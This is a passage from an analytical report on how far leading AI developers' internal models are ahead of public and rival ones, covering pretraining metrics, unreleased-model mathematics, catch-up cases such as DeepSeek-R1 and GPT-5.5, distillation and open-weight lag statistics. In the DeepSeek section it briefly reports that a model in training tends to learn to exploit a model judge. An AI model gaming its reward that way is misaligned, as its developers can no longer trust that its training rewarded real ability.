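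There are also doubts about the test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. A model might improve at predicting one company's code without improving as much at law or medicine. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

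The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may be a source of such an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspected that the published series does not correct for the change. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and a model predicts them with an average error of 0.80, the total error is 200. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model is just as good. A switch to longer tokens could therefore make the curve after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. Suleyman proposed dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens, which removes this problem. Microsoft and OpenAI could compare their scores directly only because they use the same tokenizer and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data.

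The measure's most serious limit for judging hidden capability is that it misses gains from post-training. Scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so an outsider who had seen OpenAI's scores in the summer of 2024 could have concluded that it had little in reserve, a few months before it released o1. For the same reason, a small gap in log-perplexity between public and internal models would be little reassurance today. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a related objection, that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

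As evidence for the measure, Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it moved to a model scoring about 0.76. Mowshowitz believes the account but points out that it does not show that the lower score caused the results, since everything about the models was improving at once. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The series can show that OpenAI's internal model is better at prediction than its public one, but nobody can use it to tell in advance what more the internal model can do.

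### Mathematics from unreleased models

The proofs are the most concrete evidence of what the internal models can do, because other people can check them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

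A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified that the proof was correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The main danger with a computer-checked proof is that the code proves something slightly different from the original problem. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the checkers addressed this by confirming that Alpöge's statement matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Separate checking programs also accepted the proof.

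The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right, because no proof could have met the institute's rules in two days. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

It is less clear what the proof shows about the gap between public and unreleased models. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but Mills reports that it was an unreleased "research" version. Alpöge said that he had steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their collaboration had lasted months and produced more than 250,000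 pages. Measuring how much the unreleased model contributed would require giving an equally good mathematician the public Claude and the same amount of time and computing power.

OpenAI has more results, but they have been verified less consistently. Its results on the ten problems in August came from an early version of Astra, which paying users could try about a month later. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Until mathematicians have checked those results, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the model's ability.

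Open problems also tend to make the gap between internal and public models look larger than it is. A model either proves a theorem or it doesn't, so a modest improvement can take it from no solutions to several. Pachocki recalls something like this, with answers to long-standing questions appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. The public model that month might have come close to answering many of them, but nobody would have published its failed attempts.

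### What insiders say about the distance

Mills's two dozen or more sources made the strongest claim, that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. They mentioned rapid advances in reasoning about mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, but did not quantify the gap or claim that the models had far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

The gap is probably real, given the number of sources, although some of them may have been repeating what the same colleagues told them. Many were also alarmed, and some wanted their companies to stop training new models, which gave them a reason to stress how powerful the models are. The companies' replies that Mills quotes address safety but not the size of the gap. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted that there are such models, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but gave no idea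 how good they are.

Murati described the opposite in June 2024, and both accounts could have been accurate at the time, because the advances in mathematics and the steep improvement in pretraining came in 2026. But Murati was an executive promoting a free product, which gave her reasons to understate the gap between internal and released models, and the worried employees in 2026 had reasons to exaggerate it.

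Buck and Anders give the only numerical estimate. Buck compared having a job at a leading AI company with staying outside but learning early what he would eventually learn as an outsider. He estimated how early he would have to learn it for the two to be equally useful to him for making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months, and he says that staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. At Epoch's rate of progress, 2.5 months corresponds to about three index points.

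That conversion would misuse his estimate, because the estimate covers all kinds of inside information, and he ranked knowledge of new models below knowledge of how companies train for safety and how they behave under pressure. His estimate is also smaller because he already hears rumours and talks to employees all the time, so a job would teach him less than it would an ordinary news reader.

Buck made his guess when he thought companies were releasing models quickly, and he warned that the same 2.5 months would bring far more improvement as progress accelerated. OpenAI's releases that autumn give an idea of how much. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days, or about 2.5 months, after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and nine points higher on a test of scientific work, in each case at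 less than a third of the cost.

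## Case studies of rivals catching up

How long a developer keeps its lead depends on what its rivals lack. A rival without computing power or experienced engineers may need years to catch up, while one that has both may learn most of what it needs from the leader's announcement that something can be done. The developers that caught up with GPT-3, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview started from very different positions.

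### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report, traces how other groups came to have similar models. Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, mostly between April and August 2022. Seven of them were "GPT-3-like", which roughly means similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose and at least as capable.

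DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta took much longer to copy GPT-3. It shared its copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022, which Cottier counts as 23 months after the paper.

Nobody outside DeepMind could have measured the seven-month lag at the time, because DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. Anyone comparing publication dates would have put the lag at 19 months. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about seven months before releasing it. If so, adding the seven-month catch-up lag puts OpenAI's true lead over DeepMind at about fourteen months.

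Cottier distinguishes four ways in which a model, or the ability to build one, can spread:

- Open publication: the developer makes the model, code or data public, or allows somebody else to.
- Replication: another group trains a model of identical design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to a known method and ends up with something comparable or better.
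- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

OPT-175B barely counts as a replication of GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier concedes that his threshold for replication is somewhat arbitrary. Meta gave the trained parameters only to researchers whose requests it approved. Before OPT-175B, groups acquired GPT-3-like models mainly through incremental research. Cottier counted nine such models, and none of their developers had made the parameters widely available. After its release, open publication became the main route, since more people had direct access to OPT-175B than had ever built a model like it. Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered up to then.

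A model can also spread without its developer releasing it, because other groups publish datasets, smaller models, training software and details of method that help people build another one. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. But it had published its training data, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI saved about a month by copying settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own. He thinks the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta, which had more engineers, by only two weeks.

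According to Cottier, the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise in training large models. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million in computing, and that OPT-175B's cost Meta $1.7 million. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which can be up to six times as efficient. Failed runs and preliminary experiments raise the totals to about $49 million and $6 million. A group could partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 on a computing budget of about $2 million. A group with $10 million could have made more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them.

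Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped rivals catch up, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and data, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably a bigger one would improve.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, agrees that the company clearly had the ability and resources to do so. It attributes DeepMind's decision not to build the model to incentives and appetite for risk. Unlike DeepMind's systems for Go and protein folding, GPT-3 didn't solve a recognised problem. DeepMind valued papers in elite journals, so it was unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no obvious route into one. In 2019 it was also far from clear that training a model to predict the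 internet's text would produce anything remarkable. Once OpenAI had taken that gamble and published the result, other developers could build similar models knowing that the approach worked.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Because DeepMind's work was already under way, a company starting from nothing in May 2020 would probably have needed longer than seven months.

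Cottier's findings differ a good deal in how much measurement lies behind them:

| Finding | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher after GPT-3's paper | 7 months | Dates in the two developers' papers |
| OPT-175B after GPT-3's paper | 23 months | Publication dates and benchmark scores, with a threshold that Cottier chose |
| Final training run, GPT-3 | $12 million (90% interval $5–33 million) | Calculation with uncertain inputs |
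| Final training run, OPT-175B | $1.7 million (90% interval $1.5–2.3 million) | Calculation with better inputs |
| GPT-3 paper held back | 4 months | A guess at when training ended, minus a guess at how long the paper took |
| Gopher paper held back | 9 months | Recorded training dates, minus an allowance for writing the paper |
| Extra time before another group's discovery, had OpenAI not published | 6 months (90% interval 1–18 months) | Judgement |
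| Ranking of obstacles and aids | Computing power and publicity first | Judgement, informed by the cases and by interviews |

The two delays count only the time beyond what the developers needed to write up the papers. It is fairly certain that OpenAI delayed its paper, because a senior employee told another researcher so, but the length of the delay is a guess. Cottier thinks both companies wanted, in part, to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that they did slow its spread, but he did not estimate precisely how much.

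The six-month figure is the least certain and matters most for judging whether secrecy works. It is his guess at how long another group would have taken to find either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had published neither. As evidence, he estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than the field expected, based on a weighted average of two readings of the trend in training compute and one researcher's off-hand remark. His interval is 1 to 18 months, so publication may have made almost no difference or may have saved rivals a year and a half.

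### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but they still had to find out what to reward, what data to start from, and whether they needed people to write examples of good reasoning.

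DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an open-weight rival called R1 about four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave this model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. They gave an attempt one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections, and did not otherwise judge the reasoning.

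The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the other 12 earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write attempts like the right ones and less likely to write attempts like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method only works on a base model that can already solve some hard problems some of the time.

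This training raised the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work, though nobody had shown it examples of either. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly about anything other than its training subjects. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in more stages, starting with a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and ending with training on people's preferences.

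DeepSeek's researchers found that simple rules were enough as rewards and that training could start without human demonstrations. They avoided using a second model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to learn to exploit such a judge. They used a comparison algorithm that DeepSeek researchers had already proposed.

The computing for all this cost about $294,000, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the pretraining of V3-Base, which the later training depended on. Guo and colleagues also think it helped that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took a total of 278 hours, less than twelve days. Most of the four months must have gone to other work, such as finishing the base model and developing the training method, unless DeepSeek had started before OpenAI's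 announcement.

How long R1 took to catch up depends on which o1 it had to match. OpenAI released o1-mini in September and a stronger o1 in December:

| Test | o1-mini | o1, December version | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 63.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 90.0% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Competition programming (Codeforces rating) | 1820 | 2061 | 2029 |
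| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.6% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 32.9% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.0% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 7.0% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 beat September's o1-mini on all of these tests. It matched the December version of o1, then about a month old, in mathematics and competition programming, but trailed it in science, factual recall and one of the two tests of practical coding. DeepSeek took the December scores from OpenAI's reports because it is hard to use OpenAI's models from mainland China, so differences of a point or so are not meaningful. A week after its release, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in blind comparisons on Chatbot Arena, in a ranking that corrects for the style of the answers.

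R1 caught up on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as we would expect from how DeepSeek trained it. It remained well behind at recalling obscure facts, which this training does little to teach.

OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was longer than the gap between their releases suggests, perhaps 14 months if OpenAI already had something like o1 in-house when the first reports appeared in November 2023. The lead ended soon after the public could see that the method worked. But DeepSeek was able to move so fast only because it already had a strong base model of its own.

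### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected outsiders, so OpenAI could not have learned much from using it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of those outsiders, and its tests allow a comparison between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's next model.

The most useful test is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps, and GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, did no better. Anyone judging OpenAI by that model would have thought it was well behind.

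In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished the exercise in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If a finished run on this exercise is the standard, and AISI tested the released version or an earlier one, OpenAI had a comparable model at most 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI may even have matched Anthropic by the day of Anthropic's announcement. At least one outside tester had access to GPT-5.5 by 2 April, five days before the announcement, so OpenAI cannot have begun the work in response to it. But the 2 April version may not have been as good as the one AISI tested, since a model can improve a lot without changing its name. For example, AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

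OpenAI was probably at most a few weeks behind Anthropic on 7 April, and possibly not behind at all. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month by then. Nobody has published the date when OpenAI's staff began using GPT-5.5, so it is not known which company reached this level first.

The match itself is also uncertain, because ten runs is a small sample. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Even the newer Mythos's lead of six to three could easily be luck. If the nine successes were distributed at random across the two sets of ten runs, the split would be at least that uneven about 37% of the time.

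Other results from AISI suggest that Mythos was somewhat stronger. The newer version of Mythos finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no other model had ever finished it. The newer results on six shorter tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, show little difference between the two models because both nearly always solved them. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

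AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither company's result shows that its model could break into a well-defended system. This limitation matters less for comparing the two models, since both faced the same exercise.

In Cottier's terms, this was closer to multiple discovery than anything he found in the spread of GPT-3. By 2026 OpenAI didn't need a rival's example to expect that larger and better-trained models would be good at such tasks. Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos from most of the public but couldn't delay a competitor that had nearly finished a similar model.

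### Training on a rival's outputs

Once outsiders can query a model, rivals can also catch up by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca was an early, cheap example.

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, which gives a better idea of what distillation can do. Guo and colleagues tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by DeepSeek's models. The six models learned to reason better than their original developers' instruction-tuned versions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Creating them cost DeepSeek only about $10,000 in computing, a thirtieth of what it spent on R1 after pretraining. A rival that had to query another company's model would pay that company's prices and might get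 only the final answers.

R1 itself may have benefited from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have indirectly picked up some of their knowledge. They say that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining, but outsiders can't verify this without the training data.

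There is reason to doubt that distillation explains much of R1's success in mathematics. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME during reinforcement learning, while learning from its own attempts. OpenAI's answers could have improved the base model, but they did not produce those later gains. DeepSeek also could not have copied o1's raw reasoning, since OpenAI did not show it. Distillation could have mattered more for writing and general conversation, where no program can check the answer and R1 depended more on examples.

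Even a company that suspects a rival of distilling its models will find it hard to tell how much the distillation helped. It can look for unusual accounts and count their queries, but it can't see which replies the rival trained on or how good the rival's model would have been without them. A few thousand queries could help a rival with a narrow skill or with grading answers, but they would be a tiny fraction of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason.

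Limited release makes it harder for rivals to learn from a model's replies but doesn't prevent it, because a selected customer can still save them. If only the developer's staff use a model, outsiders can't query it and would have to rely on whatever the company publishes. Rivals can study the 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, for example, but DeepSeek had about a thousand times as many examples.

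## Statistical measures of the catch-up lag

GPT-3, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview are famous models, so the time rivals took to match them may not be typical. Averages over many models are less affected by this problem. Most published averages measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters.

### How to calculate a lag

For each date, an analyst takes the best open-weight model available, finds when a closed model first scored higher, and counts the months since then. The lag is the average over all the dates. Here is a small example with invented scores:

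| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed A | 140 |
| 1 April | Closed B | 145 |
| 1 June | Open X | 141 |
| 1 July | Closed C | 153 |
| 1 September | Open Y | 147 |

On 1 August, the best open model is X, with a score of 141. A closed model first passed 141 on 1 April, so the lag is four months. On 1 September, Y is released with a score of 147. A closed model first passed that score on 1 July, so the lag falls to two months. By 1 October, no new open model has come out, so the lag has grown to three months. The average lag across the three dates is three months.

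The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. The lag measured only on days when open models come out will therefore be shorter than the average across all days.

Scores are also uncertain. If B's four-point lead over X might be due to chance, the analyst may decide that X has caught up with B. The lag on 1 August then runs only from 1 July, when C came out, and the average for the three dates drops from three months to two, although the models are the same.

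### Epoch's four months

Epoch AI calculated the catch-up lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months. The average score gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two results seem inconsistent. At the index's usual rate of about 15 points a year, 8 points should take 8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

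Most of the difference comes from Epoch's matching rule. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. An open model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining 0.4 months is well within the margin of error, since 7 to 11 points converts to between 5.6 and 8.8 months.

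Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 from the previous August but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November. By score alone, it was about five months behind. But Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If K2.6 counts under the rule as level with every closed model released in 2025, its lag on release day falls to about two and a half months, because the first better models came out on 5 February 2026.

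Four months is a reasonable estimate of how long closed models had been clearly ahead, but six months is a better estimate of how long open models took to become equally good.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had published a shorter lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 index points. The difference between the two estimates is poor evidence that the gap has widened since, because the earlier one covered almost three years, had a wide margin of error, and averaged over score levels instead of dates. The lag also varied widely within that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

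### Tests that developers cannot study for

Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the owners keep secret. An independent 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

The analysts set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months before DeepSeek-R1 did. The analysis uses about 110 such crossings. The analysts applied the same matching rule to private and public benchmarks, so the rule can't explain the difference in lag between them.

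They attribute this to developers of open models either failing to remove benchmark questions from their training data or tuning their models to do well on well-known tests. They suspect the gap on real work is even larger, because the big closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from, but they call this speculation.

Several weaknesses in the private-benchmark figure make the lag look longer than it is:

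- To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.
- Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.
- Some of the "private" benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which may have raised its scores.

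The analysts also let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, decide which crossings to keep, though they overruled it in several cases. So the lag of 8 to 10 months estimated from private tests is probably somewhat too long. Public tests understate the lag, and the true figure in the spring of 2026 was more likely above six months than below.

### Lags on particular kinds of work

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Both figures are gaps between release dates, so they show the lag at its shortest, just after a new open model arrives. According to The Decoder, AISI is concerned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of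 attack, because nobody can control who uses an open model and its safeguards are easy to bypass.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder, K3 set a record for open models but scored far below the leading US models, which averaged 76.2%.

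On other work, K3 seemed as good as the best public models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that K3 might outscore Anthropic's Fable 5, then about ten weeks old, on their combined test of programming, web research and office tasks. They still preferred Fable for their own work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Distillation could explain part of this pattern if K3 learned only some skills from a stronger model's answers.

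Cloutier and colleagues also claim that the catch-up lag halves with each era of language models. They divide the models' history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

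Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the analysts chose where each one began. They also measured how long it took to match the model that opened an era, by which point the closed developers had usually released something better. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing since. Both findings could be right, since open developers may be copying each new kind of model faster while falling further behind on tests they can't prepare for.

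### Distances among American developers, and to China

Epoch's scores also allow a comparison among closed developers. These are leading public models as of late May 2026, with the score differences converted at 15 points a year:

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind OpenAI | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 months |
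| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 months |

The American developers' scores are so close that the uncertainty in them could change the order. Google took the lead from OpenAI with the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, and OpenAI regained it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. A gap of two or three months is at the low end of LeCun's estimate from early 2023.

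Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This lag is longer than the open-weight lag, even though the best open models of 2026 are Chinese. One likely reason is that Meta's Llama models, which are American, kept the open-weight lag short in 2024.

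In January 2025, after DeepSeek's releases had sent Nvidia's share price down, Dario Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as US models seven to ten months older, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This agrees well with Epoch's average, but Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for tighter limits on chip sales to China. If DeepSeek had caught up with US models, his readers might have concluded that the export limits had failed.

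Anthropic made the same case for controls in 2026, but described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. In its view, the democracies' substantial lead was in computing power.

### Why followers arrive and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how a capability can spread quickly without the leader losing its lead. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing for training. The performance it gets is

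p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so both functions yield more each year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5.

This progress has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leading developer.

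Suppose that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor r each year, and that a follower has 1/k of the leader's computing power. The follower reaches the leader's present result after

t = ln k / ln r years

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's starting capability after t = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Over that time, the same progress makes the leader's computing power ten times as effective, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten, and further ahead if it has increased its budget. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and most of the increase came from the largest spenders.

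Recent catch-ups have been much faster than this. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. The formula gives a wait of 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in less than six months. Efficiency gains alone could explain that only if the computing power needed fell more than a hundredfold a year, which is not believable.

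Moonshot must have had other help, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is badly wrong or the index overstates Kimi's capabilities. Pilz and colleagues first assume that developers can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves, then discuss how open weights, APIs and theft loosen that restriction. A developer that can study other people's models and published methods doesn't have to wait for computing to get cheaper. The formula probably works better for a university group that wants to repeat an old result on a small budget.

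Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. But leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs, which should slow followers down. On the other hand, smaller competitors can catch up completely when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a leader had almost nothing left to gain from more computing power.

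Returns may also diminish even without a ceiling. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects each extra dollar of computing to buy less improvement, so that "meek" models trained on modest budgets eventually approach the best ones. Epoch's scores show no sign of this yet, with an average gap of 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. The index may also be a poor guide to the value of a lead. In share trading, for instance, a slightly better model can earn most of the profit.

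### The release date depends on the country

All these lags are calculated as if each release happened everywhere at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of them, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period. Meta had the highest share of releases that were late or missing in the EU, at about 26%.

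These delays seldom affected the best model at the time. The UK never had to wait for the top model on Epoch's index. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days later than elsewhere, though European programmers could use it through the API from the start. For Europeans who used only the app, the lag between this closed model and any open model that later matched it would have been 71 days shorter.

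GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that the companies had delayed or withheld in either place. American policy and limited releases such as Mythos Preview had become more important restrictions. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the limited version of Mythos, and suggests that US national security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

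### Adding the time before release

None of these measurements includes the time that models spend in-house before release. Epoch names this as a second reason why its lag may be too short, since the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. As with the invented firms Alder and Birch, the follower's own pre-release gap has to come off again:

true lead = public lag + leader's pre-release gap − follower's pre-release gap

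Cloutier and colleagues put GPT-4's gap at 218 days, or 7.2 months. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which is their assumption, Anthropic took 114 days, or 3.7 months, to release Fable 5. Nobody has published comparable figures for the Chinese open-weight developers, so the follower's gaps below are invented:

| Leader's gap (months) | Follower's gap (months) | True lead if the public lag is 4 months | True lead if it is 6 months |
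|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.7 | 1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 7.2 | 1 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With a gap like the one before Fable 5, a public lag of four months would mean a true lead of almost seven months. The correction also weakens the claim that the catch-up time is halving. If the leader always holds its models for four months and the follower releases at once, a 44% fall in the public lag, from 8.5 months to 4.8, means only a 30% fall in the true lead, from 12.5 months to 8.8.

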